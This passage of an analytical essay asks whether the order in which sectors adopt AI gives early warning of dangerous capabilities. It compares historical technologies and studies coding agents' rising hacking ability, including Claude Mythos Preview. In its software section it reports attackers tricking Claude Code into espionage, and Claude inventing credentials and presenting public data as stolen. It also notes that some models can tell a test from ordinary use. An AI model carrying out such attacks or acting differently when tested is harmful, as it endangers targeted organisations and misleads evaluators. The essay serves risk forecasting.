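This explanation is plausible, but survey evidence for it is thin. *UK firms are spending more on AI than ever before* (Hale, 2026) reports that British firms still think data is holding them back, but their opinion of their own difficulties doesn't show that better data puts one sector ahead of another. The cause could also run the other way, with firms tidying up their records because they have decided to use AI. And some firms have good data but hesitate to hand it over. *Why European businesses are not using AI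 tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found privacy concerns were among the main barriers to using AI in 2025.

*Tolerance for error* is how easily a sector can catch, undo or absorb an AI system's mistakes. A programmer can run tests on new code, and a marketing manager can read an advertisement before it goes out. In the Australian government's *AI adoption insights*, covering December 2025 to February 2026, around 65% of small and medium-sized firms not adopting AI said they distrusted its decisions or strongly preferred to keep human control.

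The British government's first survey, *AI Adoption Research* (2025), found that worries about accuracy and data security mostly did not stop businesses from using AI or delay them. This is compatible with the Australian figure, which covers only firms that had not adopted AI, and the most worried firms would be among those. The business functions in the Census supplement also fit the explanation, since a mistake in a marketing draft usually does less harm than one on a production line. But firms may have started with marketing because it is mostly writing, which language models do well.

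Finance does not fit this explanation well. Its mistakes can be very expensive, yet its use of AI more than doubled in the year to September 2025, as measured by the Census Bureau's older survey question. Tolerance for error varies more between tasks than between sectors, and AI use in finance probably grew because a bank can have staff summarise documents with AI while keeping it away from payments.

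Regulation can slow adoption by forbidding a use of AI, adding the cost of approval, or making a firm liable for mistakes. Legal uncertainty was another of the main barriers in the Eurostat data. Software, Yudkowsky's example of a relatively unregulated field, fits this explanation. But finance is near the top in adoption despite heavy regulation, and retail, which is lightly regulated, is below average.

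### Health care as a test

Health care's rate of AI use has been slightly above the national rate, whereas it should be well below if regulation decided the order. In the last survey before the "Super Intelligence" wording, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses reported using AI, against 24.6% of all firms. In the survey covering the two weeks to 1 November, the figures were 25.3% and 25.0%. These figures come from the consultancy Kent Applied's copy of the data, but its national figure for the survey that ended on 3 May matches the 19.8% that the Census Bureau published. Averaged over 12 weeks, the sector's lead fell from 2.9 percentage points last winter to 1.8 points in July to October.

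Other evidence places health care lower. It ranks below retail in Ramp's data, whereas in the Census survey about 22% of health care used AI in May, against 14% of retail. Ramp's index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, so it would miss a clinic whose medical-records system comes with an AI assistant. EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026) describes a March 2026 Census Bureau survey of households in which health care workers reported less use of AI at work than people in other occupations.

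A survey of firms and a survey of workers can disagree and both be right. In a survey of firms, a dental practice counts as a user if its receptionist drafts one letter with AI, even if nobody else there uses it. Health care may have many practices like that, and fewer in which most of the staff use AI.

Most of the reported AI use in health care is probably clerical, though the figures here aren't enough to confirm it. The Census Bureau's main question doesn't separate clerical from clinical use. An older MIT Sloan article gives scheduling operating rooms and automating billing as examples, and neither involves diagnosis. Kent Applied found that doctors' offices and other outpatient services used AI at about twice the rate of nursing and residential homes, but either kind of use could explain the gap, because doctors' offices have more bills and letters to write as well as more diagnoses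 to make.

If so, clinical rules may still be holding back the uses they cover, even though health care's overall rate is high. ("Medicine and driverless cars: slow adoption and public records" looks at those rules.) But they can't be the whole explanation. In the household survey, the second-largest adjusted gap between health care workers and others was in administrative work, which clinical rules barely touch. Privacy law may be part of the reason, since it covers billing records as well as scans.

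The sector rankings also don't show how biologists use AI, because they have no separate category for biologists. Allen points out that the Census Bureau's health category includes child care, while drug companies count as manufacturers and life-science research firms as professional services.

### When adoption pays

A simple model shows how the four drivers combine. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to give an AI system a task. The system succeeds with probability p, and success is worth V. An error that nobody catches costs L. Running the system and checking its work costs k whether or not it succeeds. The expected gain is

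pV − (1 − p)L − k

and adoption pays when this is above zero, which means when

p > (L + k) / (V + L)

The model and its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real sector. A firm that drafts advertisements might have V = 10 (the value of a success), L = 2 (the loss from an uncaught error) and k = 1 (the cost of checking). The threshold is then 3/12, so the system is worth using if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. A hospital task might have the same V but L = 200 and k = 5, which raises the threshold to 205/210, or about 98%.

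Returns are V in the formula. Better data raises the success rate, p. Tolerance for error lowers the loss from a failure, L, or the cost of checking, k, where checking is easy. Regulation can raise k by requiring tests and paperwork, or L by making the firm liable, and a ban rules out adoption. If k is greater than V, adoption isn't worthwhile at any success rate.

The drivers also affect each other, so a list of them can mislead. Raising the value of the hospital task tenfold, to V = 100, lowers its threshold to 68%, while cutting its running and checking cost from 5 to 1 lowers it only to about 96%. But if the hospital's checks caught 95% of mistakes before they did harm, the average loss from a mistake would fall from 200 to 10, and the threshold would fall to 75%. Programmers may have adopted AI so early largely because they already had automatic tests for catching their own mistakes.

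Suppose also that the system fails 40% of the time today and that its failure rate halves every year. The advertising firm should adopt it now and the hospital should wait just over four years, although both could buy the same system throughout. During those years, people watching the advertising firm would see a system that often fails and might conclude that AI was far from capable enough to be dangerous.

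Firms adopt AI first for tasks that are valuable and where mistakes do little harm. This formula doesn't account for danger, so it is partly luck whether those tasks need the same skills as breaking into networks or building a weapon.

The formula applies to attackers too, which makes precedence harder to satisfy. Someone trying thousands of networks loses almost nothing when one attempt fails. With V = 10 and both L and k at 0.1, the threshold is about 2%, far below the advertising firm's. Such criminals therefore have reason to use an AI system at least as early as any legitimate business. But someone making a biological weapon might be infected or caught after a mistake, and so would need a more reliable system.

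The model leaves out the cost real firms face in reorganising work around a new tool. According to MIT Sloan's article, inertia and the cost of adjusting may be the biggest barriers to adopting AI, as they were for the internet and double-entry bookkeeping. The article also cites the researcher Kristina McElheran, who found that AI use was more common in firms that focus on improving their processes and have the resources to do it. A shortage of skilled staff, another leading barrier in the Eurostat data, would slow a firm down even when the expected benefits of AI exceeded its costs.

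### What the surveys leave out

A firm that says it uses AI may be using very little. Economists at the St. Louis Fed found that 43% of American workers used AI on the job in early 2026, but that it accounted for only 5.2% of all work hours, as TechInformed reports. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

AI use appears much more concentrated in usage data than in surveys of firms. Computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude use, according to Anthropic, but only 4% of American jobs. In the Census survey, information firms were only twice as likely as the average firm to report using AI. Anthropic's figures probably overstate programmers' share of all AI use, because they cover only its own products and coding is a large part of its business. But the Census question understates that share, because a firm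 that runs AI agents all day gives the same answer as one that asked a chatbot a single question.

The surveys of firms also contain little information about autonomy, meaning how much an AI system decides for itself. Anthropic rated autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it higher in Claude Code, its coding agent, than in its other apps for almost every kind of output. In those other apps, a typical blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth between the person and Claude, while a typical Claude Code session contained one human instruction. Autonomy matters for warnings about behaviour because people have few chances to see what a system would do unsupervised if it waits for approval at every step.

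Some surveys measure more than whether a firm uses AI. The British government's second such survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), interviewed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April that year. It covered how often they used AI, what they spent on it, what share of staff used it and whether people oversaw the results. But managers can only report what their firm has noticed, and may not know what an agent did while completing a task.

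The Census Bureau's question also doesn't measure how capable a firm's models are. Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in the other apps. A sector could therefore have a high adoption rate and still provide little evidence about the strongest models on sale. None of these surveys measures what developers do with their unreleased models.

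## Earlier technologies: who adopted first and what it revealed

Hybrid corn, electric motors and farm tractors finished spreading decades ago, so economists can study their adoption from start to finish, which they cannot yet do with AI. Most of the first users stood to gain a lot from the version then on sale. The histories of steam boilers, dynamite and nuclear fission differ sharply on whether early users' experience also gave warning of danger.

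### Hybrid corn

Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines, and it yields more than ordinary corn, which pollinates in the open. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, asked why some American states took it up so much earlier than others. Iowa's farmers planted it on 6% of their corn land in 1935 and on 90% in 1940, when Georgia's had barely begun. Griliches fitted an S-shaped curve, called a logistic, to the record of each of 31 states:

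P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P is the share of corn land planted with hybrids and t is the time in years. K is the ceiling, where the share levels off, b is the slope, and a moves the whole curve earlier or later. Growth depends on both the current share and its distance from the ceiling, so it starts slowly, peaks when the share reaches half of K, and then slows again.

The method reduces a state's adoption history to an origin, a slope (b) and a ceiling. Griliches defined the origin as the date when planting reached 10% of the ceiling. The fourth column below shows the time planting took to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, which is about 4.4/b years.

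| State | Origin | Slope (b) | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Kentucky | 1940 | 0.59 | 7.4 | 90% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

Southern farmers started late mainly because they had no suitable hybrids to plant. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each region, and good ones for the South did not appear until the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first where they expected the most profit. A researcher in Connecticut had made hybrid seed practical in 1918, but the business took off in the Corn Belt, where the customers were. A later summary, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), reports a rank correlation of 0.7 between how densely an area grew corn and how early the companies entered it. Excluding the Southeast, where research came late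 and private seed companies met obstacles, the correlation was 0.9.

Profit also helps explain how fast farmers switched once they could. Hybrids raised yields by roughly 15–20% everywhere, so a farm that grew 50 bushels an acre could gain up to 10 bushels an acre, while one that grew 20 could gain up to 4. Two rough measures of profit, the old yield and the acres of corn per farm, accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in adoption speed between states. But Griliches acknowledged that low corn yields and poverty usually occurred together, so it is hard to tell which slowed adoption.

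The economic historian Richard Sutch, however, argued in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (2008) that hybrid corn had no clear economic advantage in 1936. Seed cost about $3 an acre and farmers expected at most 32 cents a bushel, so a hybrid had to yield about nine extra bushels an acre to pay for itself. Iowa's field tests showed gains of four to six. Sutch attributed adoption more to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture, whose head, Henry Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. Droughts in 1934 and 1936 then led more farmers to switch.

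Meyers and Rhode (2020), in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, found some support for the drought explanation, but only in Iowa, where hybrids tolerated heat better than older varieties. They also point out that Sutch's calculation leaves out seed companies' deals, some of which gave farmers enough seed for half a field and took payment out of the difference in yield. Profit therefore explains the order in which regions adopted hybrids better than it explains why the first farmers switched, since some of them may have been responding to a sales campaign.

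### Motors and tractors

Electric motors took much longer to spread. The economic historian Paul David made their slow progress famous in a 1990 article comparing the dynamo with the computer. American factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that by 1889 they had just over 15,000 horsepower of electric motors, more than a quarter of it in printing and publishing. Together, the motors supplied about 0.3% of the power driving factory machines. Steam still provided around 80% at the turn of the century. Electricity's share was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

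Printers, clothing makers and textile mills adopted electric motors first because they needed clean, steady power that was easy to control. Motors also suited businesses that needed only a little power, since small steam engines wasted fuel. For a large factory, a big steam engine was usually cheaper to run. Large factories also had working steam plants that were unprofitable to scrap, and David and Wright attribute much of the delay in switching to this.

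Early users of electric motors, such as printing works in 1890, showed that motors were clean and steady, but gave little sign of how they would later change factory design and productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Manufacturers at first just replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. Later they gave each machine its own motor, which let them build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s, after about three decades of growth below 1%. David and Wright attribute the faster growth to both electrification and changes in the labour market after mass immigration ended.

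The design of early tractors hindered their adoption on corn farms. The first popular model, Ford's Fordson of 1917, sat too low to work among rows of growing corn. A 1922 study cited in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) found that such tractors could do 77% of the field work for common grains but only 38% for row crops. A corn farmer who bought one would still need four to six horses to tend the corn, and five or six could work the whole farm without a tractor, so the purchase would have saved almost nothing.

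International Harvester solved the problem in 1925 with the Farmall, which had high clearance and adjustable wheels. Its executives had voted to stop funding the project in 1921, and it survived only because the company's president set aside a special fund. From 1925 to 1930, tractor ownership rose by an extra 0.4 percentage points for each additional percentage point of a county's farmland in wheat, while land in corn had no effect. In the 1930s, as general-purpose models took over, growth in ownership depended on land in corn instead.

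Gross found the same pattern after controlling for debt, interest rates and New Deal relief. This counts against another explanation, that Corn Belt farmers couldn't afford tractors until the New Deal brought them credit and higher prices. Farmers in North and South Dakota were also among the leading buyers in the 1920s, although foreclosure rates there were near 50%.

Tractors show that low adoption can be a poor guide to what a technology will soon be able to do. In 1922, only about 6% of farms in six Corn Belt states had a tractor, but by 1925 tractors had become useful for growing corn.

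### Shorter lags between countries

Countries tend to adopt technologies in a similar order each time, according to *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito). But late adopters no longer wait as long. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries had adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer ones. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 for those from after 2000.

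Some of that fall may be an illusion, since nobody could yet observe a 40-year lag for something invented in 2005. The whole fall is unlikely to be an illusion, because Comin and colleagues had already found that the gaps between countries closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

A technology can arrive in a country long before most people there use it much. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt new technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they eventually use them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones, although the gap shows signs of closing for the newest technologies.

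These lags are between countries, not sectors, but they suggest that late adopters of any kind now have less time to learn from earlier adopters' accidents. If a problem took 20 years to appear and be solved, the average country could once have waited for the solution before adopting the technology. With a lag of 15 years, it would already be using the technology by then.

### Steam boilers

Thomas Newcomen's steam engines began pumping water out of British mines in 1712. They ran at little more than atmospheric pressure, so most of a century of use in mines revealed little about violent explosions. Around 1800, engineers began to build high-pressure engines, which were smaller and lighter for the same power. One of Richard Trevithick's engines exploded at Greenwich in 1803, killing four men, and he added safety devices to later boilers.

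American riverboat operators adopted high-pressure steam enthusiastically. In 1816 a boiler burst on the steamboat Washington on the Ohio River, killing several people. An official tally in 1848 listed about 230 steamboat explosions since 1816, with more than 2,500 deaths. The explosions happened in front of crowds, and newspapers reported them in detail.

Congress still took a long time to act. Engineers disagreed about the cause, and some blamed explosive gases inside the boiler, a theory the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested in the 1830s. The first federal law came in July 1838, less than three months after the steamboat Moselle blew up at Cincinnati and killed more than 100 people. It required inspections but gave inspectors no real standards to apply, and the boats' owners paid the inspectors' fees. Explosions continued, and in 1852 a much stronger law required pressure tests,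 limited working pressure and made engineers obtain licences. Deaths from explosions then fell, though they didn't stop.

Americans waited 22 years after the Washington disaster for a law and 36 years for one that worked. Faster regulation was possible, since France had rules on testing and safety devices by 1823.

The American law covered steamboats but not factories. Factory owners and legislators had had 89 years to learn from steamboats when a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, killing 58 people. Massachusetts adopted a detailed boiler code two years later.

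Boilers easily meet the conditions of overlap and visibility. The pressure that turned the paddle wheel also burst the boiler, and nobody could hide the result. A burst boiler, unlike a misread medical scan, shows how much power the machine holds. Boilers meet the precedence condition only in part, because each warning sign was itself a fatal accident, though a small one compared with the harm still to come. The main failure was in lead time, since the 22 years between the Washington and the Moselle would have been more than enough for France, but Congress took 36 years to pass an effective law.

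### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 as a safer way to use nitroglycerine, a liquid explosive that had killed many people during transport and storage. Mining companies, quarries and railway builders bought dynamite openly and in large amounts.

Britain's Explosives Act of 1875 required licences for making and storing explosives, regulated their sale and transport, and gave government inspectors the power to enforce the rules. Parliament was mainly worried about accidents. The year before, a barge carrying gunpowder had blown up on the Regent's Canal in London.

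Criminals and revolutionaries began using the new explosives soon after miners did. In December 1875 a time bomb containing a nitroglycerine explosive went off early on the quay at Bremerhaven in Germany and killed about 80 people. The man who built it had planned to sink a ship and collect the insurance. From 1879 Russian revolutionaries used dynamite in attempts to kill the tsar, and Irish republicans bombed British cities between 1881 and 1885.

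On 15 March 1883 a bomb damaged government offices in Whitehall, and in early April police found a secret nitroglycerine factory in Birmingham. The government introduced the Explosive Substances Bill in Parliament on 9 April, and it became law the next day, 26 days after the Whitehall bomb. The act made it a serious crime to cause an explosion likely to endanger life, even if nobody was hurt, or to possess explosives in suspicious circumstances.

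Dynamite seems to satisfy all four conditions. The same explosive force breaks rock and buildings, and miners used dynamite openly for years before bombers did. The lead time was eight years to the Bremerhaven bomb and 14 to the Irish campaign, and Parliament showed in 1883 that it could respond in less than a month. Yet it passed the law against bombers only after the bombings, so the conditions make a warning possible but don't ensure that anyone recognises it.

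Mining showed what dynamite could do, but not that anyone would use it against people. The evidence that someone might came from an attack with gunpowder. In December 1867, the year of Nobel's patent, Irish republicans used it to blow a hole in a prison wall at Clerkenwell in London, killing 12 people. The connection is easy to make in hindsight, but at the time people had been buying gunpowder for centuries, mostly without harming anyone, and dynamite's success in the mines would have looked the same whether or not bombers ever took an interest in it.

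The Birmingham factory was discovered because the bomb-maker, who posed as a paint and wallpaper dealer, bought so much glycerine that an employee of a chemical supplier became suspicious and told the police. For that attack, the supplier's sales records gave better warning than 16 years of explosives use in mining.

### Nuclear fission

German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945. A small Soviet reactor at Obninsk began supplying electricity to the grid in 1954. Calder Hall in Britain, usually described as the first full-scale commercial nuclear power station, opened in October 1956 and also made plutonium for weapons.

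Commercial nuclear power could not have warned anyone of the bomb, because it came 11 years later. A power company has to sell electricity for more than it costs to produce, but the American government, which spent about $2 billion on the bomb during the war, had no such constraint. Similarly, a government would use Kokotajlo's imagined AI before ordinary firms did, because it could afford the AI and they could not.

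Physicists published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, and in August of that year Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a powerful bomb might be possible. This scientific warning came six years before Hiroshima, while the market gave no warning. The United States and Britain responded by trying to build the bomb before Germany did, which shows that a warning that a capability is near can also persuade people to pursue it.

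American and British physicists had agreed to keep their fission results out of the journals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. He was right to treat the silence as evidence, because physicists who had been publishing freely on a fashionable subject were more likely to stop if it had become militarily important than if it had not.

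| Condition | Steam boilers | Dynamite | Nuclear fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Yes, for high-pressure engines | Yes | Partial: reactors and bombs both use chain reactions, but a bomb needs a different design |
| Precedence | Partial: the early signs were fatal accidents | Yes | No |
| Visibility | Yes | Yes | No: the work was secret |
| Lead time | 22 years from the Washington to the Moselle, but 36 to an effective law | 8 years to Bremerhaven, 14 to the Irish campaign | Minus 11 years from commercial power; about 6 from the physicists' warning |

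### How far the comparison goes

Three cases can't show how often early use gives warning. Boilers, dynamite and fission are well known partly because they killed people, and it is easier to find the signs of a disaster once you know that it happened. A fair test would also include technologies that frightened people but turned out to be harmless. The adoption studies have a similar bias, since economists seldom collect decades of data on seeds that farmers didn't adopt. These studies are more useful for learning the order in which people adopted successful technologies than for predicting which technologies would succeed.

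The older technologies were also easier to inspect. An inspector could test a boiler to a known pressure and reasonably expect it to behave the same way the next day, whereas some AI models can distinguish a test from ordinary use. Bombers needed glycerine or smuggled dynamite, which gave suppliers and customs officers a chance to notice them.

The power of a boiler or a stick of dynamite also stayed the same after it was sold, but people can discover new abilities in an AI model long after its release, as they did with GPT-3, or extend its abilities by connecting it to new tools. A sector's safe experience with a model is therefore weaker evidence of future safety than a mine's safe experience with dynamite was. An AI developer can also replace the model behind a service overnight for every customer at once, whereas a farmer who wanted a tractor that could handle corn had to buy a new one,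 and manufacturers took years to build enough of them.

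## Software development and the hacking ability that came with it

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, and coding's share of AI use is still far larger than its share of jobs. Their ordinary work is also closer than any other sector's to one of the dangerous capabilities, breaking into networks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to make it generally available. If the order of adoption can give early warning of any dangerous capability, it should have done so for hacking.

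### What coding and hacking have in common

A programmer who joins a project has to read other people's code and work out what it does, which is often not quite what they intended. Much of the job is finding faults by trying something, seeing how the program responds and trying again, sometimes for days. Someone who wants to break into a system reads the same kind of code, looks for the same kind of fault and needs the same persistence, but exploits the fault instead of repairing it.

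A developer that trains a model to be a better programmer may make it a better hacker without meaning to. Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that this happened with Mythos Preview. They write that they did not explicitly train the model for its security skills, which followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The same improvements made it better at repairing flaws.

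Only Anthropic knows exactly how it trained the model, but some outside evidence fits. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For ordinary software tasks, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months using data from METR, a research non-profit.

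Coding and hacking skills can rise together for separate reasons, so an unintended experiment by the Chinese developer Moonshot is better evidence. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, and The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the removed material.

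The overlap is only partial, though, because finding a flaw is a different skill from writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Programmers look for flaws all the time but almost never need to write an exploit. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was good at finding flaws but bad at writing exploits. Starting from flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. A software company could have used Opus 4.6 all day without learning how soon a successor would become good at writing exploits.

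### From beginners' exercises to whole networks

In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level security tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing by the policy group IAPS, says an AI model first discovered a previously unknown flaw that same year and credits Google's security research team, Project Zero. Through most of 2025, the number of such discoveries reported at a time ranged from one to tens, and then Opus 4.6 found more than 500.

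Coding agents spread over the same period. A coding agent edits files, runs programs and corrects its own mistakes with little supervision, whereas earlier assistants mostly suggested the next few lines of code. Anthropic launched its agent, Claude Code, as a preview in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. By November, its annualised revenue had reached $1 billion.

| Date | Coding agents | Measured hacking ability | Known misuse |
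|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Mostly assistants that suggest code | Beginner-level tasks; first unknown flaw found by AI | – |
| Feb–May 2025 | Claude Code goes on sale | A model completes an expert-level AISI task for the first time | – |
| Sept 2025 | – | – | AI-run espionage against about 30 targets |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Code reaches $1 billion in annualised revenue | AISI puts the doubling time at 8 months | Anthropic discloses the espionage |
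| Early 2026 | – | Opus 4.6 finds over 500 flaws; AISI's doubling time falls to 4.7 months | One attacker uses AI against nine Mexican government bodies |
| April 2026 | – | Mythos Preview completes a simulated attack on a whole network | – |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's annualised revenue reaches $65 billion, with much of the recent growth from coding agents | Freely downloadable models are 4–7 months behind the best | – |
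| Nov–Dec 2026 | – | A downloadable model matches one that Anthropic released in June; two OpenAI models beat AISI's hardest test | – |

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and traced it to a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had tricked Claude Code into attacking about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. AI did 80–90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Anthropic lists coding skill among the things that made the campaign possible.

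Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had stolen. The spies could tolerate these mistakes because they lost little when an attempt failed, which fits the adoption formula.

IAPS reports that in the Mexican case, a single attacker took hundreds of millions of citizens' records in under two months. Both attacks came before Mythos Preview was available outside Anthropic.

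### Mythos Preview and the restricted release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February 2026 (*System Card*, 2026), after a 24-hour review meant to ensure that it would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic announced the model and published its System Card on 7 April, so the company knew of the model's abilities six weeks before the public did.

In that time the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in a widely used video program, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Finding and exploiting flaws did not require much money or security training. The search that found the 27-year-old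 flaw took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no background in security asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one in the morning.

Outsiders could check little of this at first, because more than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues did have contractors review 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of them the contractors gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model.

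In independent tests by AISI, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on isolated expert-level exercises, which no model could do before April 2025. AISI also tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which an attacker has to chain many steps together. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also finished a second range, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

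These networks were easier to attack than real ones because nobody was defending them, the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself.

Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave the model to defenders first. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the jump in writing exploits as one of the main reasons for holding the model back. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. About 150 more organisations joined later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

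IAPS points out that the arrangement's early partners were mostly makers of office and internet software, and that the big manufacturers of industrial control equipment, which runs power grids and water plants, appeared to be missing. By September 2026 Anthropic had made the restriction a regular practice. Its *System Card* (2026) for that month's models describes one model sold in two forms: a general one with extra safeguards against hacking and biology tasks, and a restricted one called Mythos.

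### How big the jump was

Companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate what their products can do, even when that means calling them dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into a single index and fitted a straight line to the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

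Someone who extended the line in March 2026 would have expected a model this good in about November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027.

Sceptics had noticed that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. According to Epoch AI, the scores were similar because some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and because both models were close to the maximum score on several of the older tests. The two models' scores did differ on newer, harder tests.

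The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws than on exploiting them. Twenty-one organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Glasswing had also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found as much with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI scanners. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier says it is simply untrue that the model is better than others at finding flaws, and he objects to Anthropic's refusal to release the details.

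Epoch AI's division of the evidence seems right. AI's skill at finding faults, which software companies had been using for a year, was already good and improved gradually, while the skill they had no use for improved suddenly.

### Who gave the warning

Software companies outside the early circle of partners could not have reported what Mythos Preview could do, because they did not have it. Their reports on the older model, Opus 4.6, would have been reassuring. In March 2026 Anthropic itself wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was accurate, but a month later it was a poor guide to what Mythos Preview could do.

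The figures on programmers that outsiders can watch most easily are about output, and these are a weak gauge of ability. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of software by only 30%. Before a release, people also have to decide what to build, review the code and test the product. Suppose that writing code takes a share w of the work behind a release, and that AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else. The number of releases is then multiplied by

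1 / (1 − w + w/2.8)

which comes to 1.3 when w is about 0.36. With that value of w, a model that wrote code instantly would still raise releases by only 56%. The 180% is the top of a range, so this is an illustration and not an estimate. But it shows how a model could go on improving long after the number of releases had levelled off, and nothing in such figures would have registered a change from 2 working exploits to 181.

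Glasswing's partners did see the ability first hand, and by 22 May they and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. The public learns of such flaws late, with good reason. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a fix is available. Anthropic's May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) therefore calls disclosed flaws a lagging indicator of what models can do. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its findings, but the security firm VulnCheck found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates in five months, so its dates don't show when outsiders could have learned of the findings.

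Attackers' use of AI gave an earlier sign. The espionage campaign, which became public five months before Mythos Preview, showed that AI could do most of the work of an attack. But the warning came from a real attack and from Anthropic's monitoring of its own service. Anthropic noted that it can see only how people use Claude. If the same group had downloaded a model and run it privately, no company would have had the records.

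The warning about Mythos Preview came from deliberate tests of its hacking ability, a skill that ordinary customers never use. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests.

To estimate how much warning the tests gave, we need a date for the harm. A reasonable stand-in is the day when anyone could get the same ability without safeguards, usually from an open-weight model, which people can download and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that such models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure from Epoch AI's index. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a British and American government test also from July 2026, still placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 well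 below the leading closed models.

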